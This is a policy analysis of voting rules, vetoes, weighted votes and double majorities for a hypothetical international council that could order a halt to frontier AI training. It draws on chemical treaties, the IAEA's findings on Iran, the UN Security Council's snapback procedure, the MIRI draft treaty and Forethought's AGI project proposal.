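The Stockholm Convention requires its 186 parties to eliminate or restrict the chemicals on its lists, so its decisions are more burdensome than Rotterdam's. Its conference also seeks consensus, but if it cannot reach one, it can list a chemical by a three-quarters vote. In 2015 it voted on pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative, because India would not join a consensus. The listing passed with very few votes against.

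A party to the Stockholm Convention can refuse a new listing by notifying the treaty's depositary, the UN official who keeps the treaty records. When it joins, a party can also declare that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. India had made this declaration, so the vote committed the majority and left India free to continue. An opt-out like this makes outvoting a state much less consequential, but it is of limited use for an AI halt, because a halt that applied to everyone except A would stop A's competitors and leave the most advanced training runs going.

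A closer comparison came in 2025, when both conferences considered chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide. The Stockholm conference agreed to eliminate it, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Days later, in the same building and with many of the same delegates, the Rotterdam conference could not agree on the milder step of sharing information about it. Russia denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria, and other states feared for crops such as bananas and rice. The official draft report, Rotterdam Convention (2025), sets out their objections without naming them.

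It is tempting to credit the voting rule for the whole difference, but the treaties differ in other ways that make agreement easier in Stockholm:

- Stockholm can grant exemptions for particular uses, while a chemical is either on Rotterdam's list or off it. In 2025 delegates asked for so many exemptions that one complained they had "bypassed rigorous review" by the expert committee.
- Stockholm has a financial mechanism and regional centres to help poorer countries comply. Rotterdam has no financial mechanism.
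- Stockholm's committee assesses the chemical itself in three stages. Rotterdam's committee checks whether national restrictions meet the treaty's criteria, and Brazil has complained about the quality of the restrictions it relies on.
- A state that has already accepted a ban under Stockholm may see no benefit in a second set of controls. Some states made that argument in 2025 about mercury and methyl bromide, which other treaties already cover.

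Objectors to a Rotterdam listing also worry about effects outside the treaty. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and Argentina argues that private certifiers then shut its farmers out of markets. Observers replied that certifiers had named many of these pesticides before Rotterdam did. A study on the treaty's website found no conclusive evidence that listing affected prices or trade in certain pesticides. Even if an AI agreement didn't require a halt after a finding, states might still fight the finding for similar reasons, since investors and insurers could react to it on their own.

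A right to vote on one type of decision does not carry over to the rest. Stockholm's parties were deadlocked over a procedure for dealing with non-compliance from their first conference until 2023, because they would settle it only by consensus. An AI treaty that allowed a vote on the finding but required consensus on the inspection budget or the appointment of experts would give A and B another way to block it.

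### A finding against a state

The closest existing equivalent to a finding on AI is made by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. Unlike a finding about a chemical, this decision concerns a government that can defend itself. In Forethought's survey, security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity, but the IAEA works by majority. The Board needs two thirds to set its budget and elect the agency's director general, but only a simple majority of those present and voting to find non-compliance, so abstentions do not count.

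Iran's case shows how slowly a body can act even with such a low requirement. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Over the following year, inspectors established that Iran had hidden nuclear material and activities from the agency. The Board responded by adopting a series of resolutions without a vote. They criticised Iran, sometimes sharply, but did not find it in non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran at the time and did not want to send the matter to the UN Security Council.

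The Board made the finding in September 2005, three years after the first public evidence, when those talks had broken down and Iran had resumed converting uranium. The vote passed by a clear majority, with Venezuela against and a large group abstaining, including Russia and China. The resolution left open when the Board would report Iran to the Security Council. Iran restarted enrichment research in January 2006, and in February the Board voted to report it, this time with Russia and China in favor and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against. Iran responded by ending its voluntary cooperation with more intrusive inspections and expanding enrichment, and sanctions followed.

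In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, after an investigation of about six years into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Russia and China voted no, and many members abstained. A consensus rule, or a veto for either country, would have blocked the finding. Iran announced that it would open another enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and within weeks Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel had prepared its attack well before the vote, so the order of events does not show that the finding caused it. In November 2025 the Board voted to demand an account of Iran's enriched uranium and access to the bombed sites, and Iran then declared a recent inspection arrangement void.

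The simple majority let the Board act against the wishes of two great powers, but not quickly, because for three years the members that could have supplied a majority preferred to negotiate. None of the findings stopped enrichment. The Board's position was also easier than an AI council's would be in one respect, since Iran was a middle-sized power facing a majority that included the United States. A finding against a company in A or B would face opposition from one of the strongest members, and members may also come under pressure over their votes, as some reportedly did over Iran.

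If an AI council also counted only the votes cast, members that fear A but privately accept the evidence could help a finding pass by abstaining. But a finding could then pass by three votes to one with three abstentions, letting three of the seven states halt the training of the most powerful member. To guard against this, a drafter could require a minimum number of yes votes as well as a majority of those cast.

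### Bargaining when a vote is possible

The right to call a vote affects negotiations even if nobody uses it. A member can safely refuse every proposal when decisions require consensus, but when five votes are enough, a member who refuses risks a result it had no influence on.

Suppose that member A would lose 10 units from the full halt that a finding would start, but only 6 from a gentler halt with time to wind down training. If the council makes no finding, A loses nothing. A believes that the full halt would pass a vote with probability *q*, so its expected loss from refusing to negotiate is 10*q*, and it will prefer the gentler halt if *q* is above 0.6. The other members value the full halt at 10 and the gentler one at 7, so they will prefer a deal to a vote if *q* is below 0.7. Both sides would therefore rather make a deal if *q* is between 0.6 and 0.7.

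If a contested vote also leaves each side one unit worse off through lost time and ill will, the range widens to between 0.5 and 0.8. Below that range A refuses, and above it the others vote. This is one reason bodies with voting rules can go years without a formal vote. Forethought notes that formal votes are rare at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, although both have elaborate rules for them. A record of unanimous decisions is therefore poor evidence that a body could manage without the right to vote.

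Stockholm's exemptions look like the settlements this model predicts, since a state that might lose a vote has a reason to ask for special treatment instead of blocking. But the council should bargain only over the terms of the halt. Whether a system has reached the trigger is a question of fact, and compromising on it makes the finding less accurate. The IAEA Board's early resolutions on Iran kept every member's support by leaving out the one conclusion that mattered legally. If the council can negotiate the wording of a finding, A will focus its effort there. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the wording in advance and letting the council choose only yes or no.

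There is still a reasonable case for consensus. States are more likely to carry out a decision they have accepted, and some will not join a body that can outvote them. The American and Russian warnings at Rotterdam in 2008 may have been bluffs, but the other parties had no easy way to find out. An AI agreement without A or B would be nearly useless, whereas a chemicals treaty can still work without a large exporter. But if the parties keep A in the treaty by promising that it can always block a decision by objecting, they give up the ability to make a finding against it.

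The usual compromise is to seek consensus first and vote only as a last resort, but it is hard to decide when to stop seeking consensus. The Rotterdam clause refers to exhausting "all efforts" but doesn't define when that has happened, and an opponent can always suggest another meeting. The 2023 appeals show how much time a determined minority can use up even after someone has called a vote. An AI clause should specify who may call the vote and that no member can appeal against holding it.

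### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body, has yet to show whether it will decide by consensus or by a counted vote. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, a year after China proposed it. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see it as part of a Chinese effort to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

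The organisation does not appear to have published a decision rule. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the fullest public description of its work, covers its aims and functions but not how members will decide. The functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software, but not judging whether an AI system is too dangerous to develop further. Members could reasonably accept a loose majority rule for technical standards. If they later wanted to make findings about each other's AI systems, they would need to renegotiate the voting rule, and by then they would know which of them stood to lose.

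## Deciding whether leading AI powers get a veto

A veto gives a few named members the blocking power that consensus gives to everyone. The best-known example is in the UN Security Council, which has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Article 27 also requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes, though members have rarely applied this rule.

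Procedural decisions in the UN Security Council need any nine votes, and no member can veto them. But in 1945 the powers sponsoring the Charter declared that a vote on whether a question was procedural was open to veto. A permanent member could therefore veto the claim that a matter was procedural and then veto the matter itself. If an AI treaty gives leading AI powers a veto over findings but not over requests for more tests, it should list which decisions they can veto. Otherwise one of them can argue that a request for tests is the first step of a finding, and so can be vetoed.

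### Why the founders accepted it

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by an independent organisation that follows the Council, gives several reasons why other states went along with it. Any member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, so confining the veto to five states looked like an improvement. The League had also faltered without the United States, which never joined. States also accepted that a major power should be able to block enforcement measures that might involve its own armed forces.

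Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states. Some also warned that naming permanent members in the Charter would make the United Nations hard to adapt when power shifted. They lost because the major powers would not create the organisation without a veto. Tom Connally, a US senator at the founding conference in San Francisco, told the objectors they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

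The point about armed forces applies to AI in a different form. Only a country's own government can readily stop a training run inside its borders, so enforcing a finding against one of its companies depends on that government. The warning about shifting power also applies, because a treaty that named the United States and China as veto holders would keep them in that position even if another country's companies overtook theirs.

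### Whom vetoes have protected

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments up to the end of 2025.

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 |
| United States | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
| China | 21 |
| France | 18 |

The rows add up to 318 because they leave out two vetoes cast in private meetings, whose official summaries did not name the members who cast them. Vetoes have become more frequent again. Permanent members cast 36 between 1990 and 2014, and 47 in the next ten years. In 2024 they blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. In 2025 the United States vetoed two drafts on the war in Gaza, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine.

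Permanent members of the UN Security Council have repeatedly used the veto to protect themselves from judgment. The UN's official list of vetoes, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, includes ones cast by the Soviet Union after it sent troops into Hungary in 1956, by the United States after it invaded Grenada in 1983, and by Russia on February 25, 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

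Vetoes have protected allies at least as much as the states that cast them. The United States has used its veto most often to block decisions that it thought would harm Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. If A had a veto over AI findings, it could likewise protect a company in a friendly state, perhaps one that trains its models on A's chips.

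The vetoes most relevant to an AI council are those that stopped an investigation. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three drafts that would have extended an inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the inquiry closed. Seven months later, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's inspectors assign blame. The work continued only because a second body could take it over. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. If an AI council must renew its expert body's mandate every year, any veto holder can avoid a finding by blocking the renewal, without having to vote on the finding itself. A permanent mandate would prevent this.

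The count also understates the veto's effect, because states often drop a draft once they know a permanent member will block it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate most vetoes within ten working days. The vetoing member does not have to explain itself, though every one has chosen to speak. Vetoed drafts peaked two years after this practice began, so public debate does not seem to deter members much.

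The other members also cannot easily remove the veto, because amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If A and B won't join an AI treaty without a veto, the drafter could make it expire after, say, five years unless the council renews it by an ordinary majority. A and B might refuse an expiring veto, but removing a permanent one later would require their consent.

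### Would A and B join without one?

The League's failure and the UN's survival are only weak evidence that great powers join only bodies they can block, since the two organisations were founded 25 years apart and differed in many other ways. Great powers have also joined bodies where others can outvote them. The United States, Russia and China all sit on the IAEA's Board, where none of them has a veto. But as recognised nuclear-weapon states they accept only limited inspections, so almost all of its findings concern other countries.

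The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder for the veto's defenders to explain. The United States and Russia both joined, although it required them to destroy their stockpiles and gave neither a veto, since its Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. But in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A might similarly join an AI treaty that had no formal veto and then give itself a right of refusal in domestic law. The other members would still gain something, because A would have to break the treaty openly instead of blocking a finding within the rules.

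A veto also serves to keep the peace by stopping a majority from ordering action against a nuclear power that would resist by force. This is a better argument for a veto over enforcement than for one over findings. The council could make a finding by majority and give A and B a veto only over penalties for ignoring it. A would still oppose the finding but could not stop the council from stating that a system had reached the trigger.

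### Sanctions that returned because a vote failed

A veto blocks whatever the council has to vote *for*, so its effect depends on how the treaty words the question. Iran's nuclear deal of 2015 used this to get around Russia and China. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions in six earlier resolutions, and set out a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback:

1. A state that was party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments.
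2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that *kept the sanctions lifted*.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Keeping the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could force their return by voting no. This is a *reversed veto*, the power of one member to bring a measure into force by blocking the vote that would prevent it.

The first attempt failed because of a dispute over who could start the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, most of them arguing that a state that had left the deal could no longer use snapback. The Council's president took no action, and the United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, with little effect.

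France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, and the right to use snapback would expire on October 18, 2025. Before and during the 30 days, they offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| August 28 | France, Germany and the UK notified the Council | None |
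| September 19 | A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
| September 26 | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
| September 27 | The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York | None |

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the September 19 resolution because no other member had done so within the ten days allowed. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both texts, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

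Nobody needed the reversed veto, since the resolution got only four of the nine votes it required. The wording of the question still decided the outcome. If the Council had instead voted on a resolution to restore the sanctions, and every member had held to its position, the nine states would have had just enough votes to pass it. Russia and China would then have vetoed it, leaving Iran free of UN sanctions.

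Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the European states' notification was void because those states had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On October 18, Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, was still calling the snapback illegal a year later, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

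Russia and China also had ordinary vetoes over the measures needed to carry out the sanctions. Snapback had authorized a panel of experts to monitor compliance, and the UN Secretary-General proposed its members, but they never won approval. On September 17, 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for the extension, Somalia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The American envoy said the experts would have exposed banned cooperation between Iran and its partners. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of US strikes on Iran during negotiations when the General Assembly debated the veto two weeks later.

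The sanctions therefore remain in force for the states that recognise them, but there are no UN experts to report violations. France's ambassador said his government would study other ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several states set up after the North Korea panel closed. An AI treaty could face the same problem. If B forced a halt through a reversed veto, A could declare the halt void and then use an ordinary veto to stop the council from appointing inspectors. A treaty that reverses the veto for the finding should also reverse it for the inspectors and their budget.

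### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft treaty for stopping frontier AI training combines both kinds of veto. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to ban AI far more capable than humans until someone can build it safely. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. It appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which monitors chips and training. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

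The draft limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start, which is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

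| Act | Who has to agree | What one Executive Council member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting a run above 10²⁴ FLOP from the ban | The technical body | Veto the exemption |
| Starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector, in writing | Stop the run from starting, through its inspector |
| Pausing a run because of worrying capabilities | The technical body | Veto the pause, even for its own company |
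| Changing a threshold in an emergency | The Director-General | End the change after 30 days by withholding approval |
| Changing a threshold permanently | The technical body | Veto the change, whether it tightens or loosens the limit |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Both Executive Council members | Block the inspection, even on its own territory |
| Ruling that a state broke the agreement | Both Executive Council members | Block a ruling against itself |

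The approval rule for medium-sized runs works like a reversed veto, since China's inspector can stop an American run by refusing to sign. The draft does not limit the grounds for refusal. If each inspector independently rejected one safe run in ten, 19% of safe runs would never start.

The power to pause a run is the closest thing in the draft to a finding about capability, and it is much weaker. Suppose an American company has begun an approved run and monitoring shows that the system can carry out AI research on its own. The technical body orders a pause, and the United States vetoes the order. China's inspector has already approved the run, and the draft does not say whether an inspector can withdraw approval once training has started. China and the United States could each refuse to approve the other's future runs, but that would not stop this one.

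The Director-General's other option is to lower the threshold at once so that the run becomes illegal. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Thirty days is shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic voluntarily delayed its own pretraining. The draft leaves open whether a member can veto an emergency change during the 30 days, as the general veto over the technical body seems to allow, and whether the Director-General can issue the same change again on day 31. If the emergency limit stayed in force until both members agreed to lift it, neither could wait for it to expire, but a mistaken limit would be much harder to remove.

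A state can prevent an inspection of itself by blocking consensus in the Executive Council. Even if it has agreed in principle, it can still reject the proposed inspectors, because both it and the state requesting the inspection must approve them. No clause removes the suspected state's vote. However, these inspections are meant for suspected hidden sites. Inspectors would already be present at declared data centers, and both countries would keep using their intelligence agencies without needing a vote.

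If the two members disagree about a violation, each can still act under the draft. A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. These are meant to be a last resort, but they don't require the Executive Council's permission. The Council reviews them afterwards by consensus, so the attacking state can block a ruling that it acted wrongly. The draft also lets the United States veto an inspection that might have cleared it, which makes China more likely to act on suspicion alone.

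Each member also has control over appointments and money. If the two states cannot agree on a Director-General or a budget, the technical body may have neither. The Iran panel, which formally existed for a year without any members, suggests this danger is real. The Executive Council can also admit other states, though MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Each new member would add another veto. If each member had an independent 10% chance of objecting, two members would agree 81% of the time and five only 59%.

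Under this draft, the ban on large runs is already in force, so requiring consensus lets either state keep it in place by refusing to loosen it. But a fixed limit on computation grows weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If this continued for two years, a run at the legal limit could produce a system that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The draft restricts research to slow that trend. If the restrictions failed, the limit would have to come down, and either state could veto the reduction.

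### Vetoes in the example council

The ordinary and reversed vetoes can be compared under the same assumptions using the example council. Under an *ordinary veto*, a finding needs four of the seven votes, including those of A and B. Under a *reversed veto*, any member can notify the council that a system has reached the trigger, and the halt then begins unless four members, including A and B, vote to let training continue. A third design, a *joint veto*, blocks a finding only if A and B both vote against it.

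Each cell below gives the probability that the halt begins when the trigger is real, followed by the probability that it begins when the trigger is not real. Members who judge the evidence are right 80% of the time, and nobody abstains.

| Rule | All seven judge the evidence | A and B both always back training | A always backs training, B always backs a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes, no veto | 0.967 / 0.033 | 0.737 / 0.007 | 0.942 / 0.058 |
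| Ordinary veto | 0.636 / 0.011 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reversed veto | 0.989 / 0.364 | 0.737 / 0.007 | 1 / 1 |
| Joint veto | 0.937 / 0.029 | 0 / 0 | 0.942 / 0.058 |

The ordinary veto performs poorly even when A and B are honest. A plain five-vote rule, at 0.852 and 0.005, does better on both measures, so a drafter who wants to guard against false alarms should require a fifth vote instead. Giving A and B a veto can be justified only as a way to get them to join.

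The reversed veto rarely misses a real crossing. But even if all members vote honestly, they would begin a halt in 36% of cases where no system had reached the trigger, because one mistaken vote from A or B is enough. If there were one mistaken notification each quarter and errors were independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary halt in a year would be 84%. A treaty with this rule should therefore allow a notification only after an expert report.

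When A and B are rivals, the reversed veto lets B impose a halt on A whatever the evidence. Suppose a company in A is ahead and B sends a notification. A and the five other members vote to let training continue, but B votes no, so the motion fails despite its six-to-one majority and the halt begins. Under the ordinary veto, A would have blocked the finding just as easily. In both cases, one state's interest decides the result, however the other members vote.

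If the halt covers every member, B has to stop too, which will deter it from seeking a halt only if it would lose more by stopping than by falling further behind. Suppose A would lose 10 units from a halt and B would lose 5, but B expects to lose 8 if A keeps its lead. B then gains 3 from a halt, even when no system has reached the trigger. A could offer B something worth between 3 and 10 units, such as access to advanced chips, to let training continue, and both would be better off. They would be just as willing to make that deal if a system had reached the trigger, and B could threaten another notification as soon as the rules allowed.

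Requiring B to find supporters would limit this power. If B needed two of the other five members to agree, the probability of an unnecessary halt in the rivalry case would fall from 1 to 0.263. If it needed three, the probability would fall to 0.058, but B and three others make four votes, so this is the four-vote rule without a veto.

The joint veto may be the better compromise if A and B insist on some special protection. While they are rivals, it works exactly like the four-vote rule, because B will not help A block a finding. It fails when A and B both want training to continue, which could happen if each thought it was about to take the lead. The Security Council's history suggests how often two powers might side with each other. If a block there had required two permanent members, Russia alone could not have stopped eight of the 18 Syria drafts, but the other ten would still have failed,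 as would the resolution on the Iran panel. Security Council Report found that China had cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia.

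## Giving states unequal votes

A treaty can protect powerful states without naming any of them as veto holders. Under *weighted voting*, a member's votes depend on a measure such as how much money it contributes. Under a *double majority*, a decision must pass two counts, such as one by number of states and one by population. Drafters can also divide the members into groups, such as developing and developed countries, and require a majority in each.

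In the decades after the Second World War, about 20% of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting, according to Forethought. It suited bodies that managed trade in a single commodity, because exports and imports were an obvious basis for allocating votes. An AI council would have to choose among several measures, each favouring different states.

### Weighted votes at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, is "a quota-based institution" (IMF, 2026). Each member's quota determines its required contribution and most of its votes. Every member also gets the same small number of basic votes. The United States has about 16.5% of all votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives 17.43%, which appears to be the US share of quotas, before basic votes are counted.

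Most IMF decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but some need 70% of all votes, and the most important, including changes to quotas, need 85%. Members that together hold just over 15% of the votes can therefore block the most important decisions, and only the United States holds that many by itself. If the required majority were 83% instead of 85%, the United States would need an ally to block these decisions.

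The veto also protects the American share of the votes, because changing the shares requires an 85% majority. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but it still has only about 6% of IMF votes. The formula that guides quotas dates from 2008. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that a reform agreed in 2010 waited five years for US approval.

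Even an increase that leaves voting shares unchanged can stall. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% rise in quotas, which required the consent of members holding 85% of quotas. By late October 2025, 132 members had consented, but they held only 72.78% (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*). Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the US Congress had still not approved the increase. The Fund has extended the deadline for consent to November 15, 2026, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026).

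A state that thinks it has too few votes can also set up its own institution. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers see China's dissatisfaction as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. AI capabilities shift much faster than national economies, so voting weights fixed in an AI treaty could be out of date within a year or two. The treaty should require automatic recalculation, because any state that stood to lose votes would resist renegotiation.

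### Two counts in the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws. Most proposals need the support of at least 55% of the states (15 of them), together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a proposal does not come from the European Commission, the required share of states rises to 72%. The Council updates its population figures every year, which avoids the IMF's problem of outdated weights.

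The population test normally lets states with more than 35% of the EU's population block a law. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47%. But under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a blocking minority must include at least four states. If those three vote against a law and the other 24 vote for it, it passes, although those 24 have only about 53% of the population.

To apply these tests to the example council, suppose A has 10% of the council's total population, B and C have 40% each, and the other four states share the remaining 10%. A finding needs four states that together have 65% of the population, so B and C could each block it alone, but A could not.

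Copying the EU's four-state condition would make the population test useless in such a small council, because any finding with four yes votes would have at most three opponents and would always pass. Requiring at least three states to block would work better. A and B would then need an ally to block a finding, and the population test could still stop one that had only four supporters.

### Majorities within groups

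The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used two voting tests. Its parties can *adjust* the treaty by tightening the limits on chemicals it already covers. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and needs no ratification. The parties must try to reach consensus, but they can vote as a last resort.

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed support from two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Developed countries consumed most of these chemicals, so developing countries could not pass an adjustment without them. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test. An adjustment now needs support from two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5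 and a majority of all the others.

The consumption test also worked against the treaty's goal of ending consumption, because a country that complied would lose influence to one that did not. If two countries each consume 50 units and one cuts its consumption to 10, its share of the total falls from 50% to 17% and the other's rises to 83%. Weighting votes on AI by computing power would similarly reward a state for building more data centers while others held back.

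With separate majorities, states would argue about who belongs in each group instead of how much each vote should weigh. If A and B formed a group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If C joined them, any two of the three would be a majority, so no member could block a finding alone, but A and B could still block one together.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a softer version of this rule. Its Council has four chambers: four large consumers of the relevant minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters and 24 developing states. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole Council and at least a tie in every chamber, as Forethought explains. If a chamber contained only A and B, both would have to oppose a finding to stop it, which is the joint veto described earlier.

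### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system, gave its members weighted votes but limited the power of its dominant member, the United States. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it shared control mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served only rich countries. And it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations.

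American officials also had commercial reasons. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) says European participation was desirable for a commercially viable system. It also predicts that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". The United States therefore had reason to settle quickly on interim terms and leave the permanent ones for later. Letters published by the State Department show that European governments improved their position by refusing to negotiate one at a time.

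The members based votes on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 61 votes out of 100. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. The rules appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966):

- Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone once enough other members were present for a valid meeting.
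- Fourteen important matters, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in total.
- If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for the choice of the basic satellite system and for certain budgets, contracts and launches.

Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. During the first 60 days, the United States therefore needed the support of at least one European member on important matters, even if those three agreed. After that, it could proceed without Europe on matters covered by the lower requirement, so European members could only delay those decisions.

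New members could take up to 17% of the votes. That would have left the United States with at least 50.6% but cut the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan to about 7.1%, so those three would no longer have been enough. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40%.

Intelsat's rules limited what the United States could do over its allies' objections, but never let the allies act without it. That suited an organisation whose largest member wanted to build something. In an AI council, A would usually want to prevent a finding, and lowering the number of votes required over time, on Intelsat's model, would not help if every finding still needed A's votes. The number of votes A's opponents need would have to fall, for example from five out of seven to four after 60 days.

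### Forethought's proposal for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Members of the proposed project would develop AGI together and ban frontier training outside it. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

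Votes would be allocated according to shares in the project. The United States would have 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that do not train frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. China could invest but would not be a founder. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

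The two-thirds requirement may be a weaker check than it looks. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23% and members counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the requirement alone. The main proposal would still require five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that test, so it would let the United States make every major decision without any ally.

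Neither of the proposal's two lists of major decisions includes stopping the project's own training. The table assumes that unlisted decisions need a simple majority, and it follows the draft treaty except where it mentions the founders' test.

| Decision | Listed as major? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the project's own training | No | The United States alone |
| Allowing a member to train above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project | No | The United States alone |
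| Changing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit | No | The United States alone |
| Deploying a model | Yes | Two thirds of votes, plus six founders in the main proposal |
| Enforcing the agreement | Yes | Two thirds of votes |
| Ruling that AGI exists | No | An expert committee, if necessary |

The expert committee's ruling is the closest thing in the draft to a finding. It would start a period of up to five years in which members had to agree on permanent arrangements, but it would not stop training. Members would also adopt, by a two-thirds vote, a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules for developing more capable systems that could require a halt at a stated level of capability. The draft does not specify who would decide that a system had reached that level, so the United States could probably decide this by simple majority too.

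Both lists are only examples, and members might agree to treat a halt as major. That would stop the United States from ordering a halt alone, but it would not let the others order one, because they have at most 48% of the votes. It could even make a halt harder to order, since any four founders could block one. The better change would be to make *continuing* past a trigger a major decision. Four founders could then stop training by withholding their agreement.

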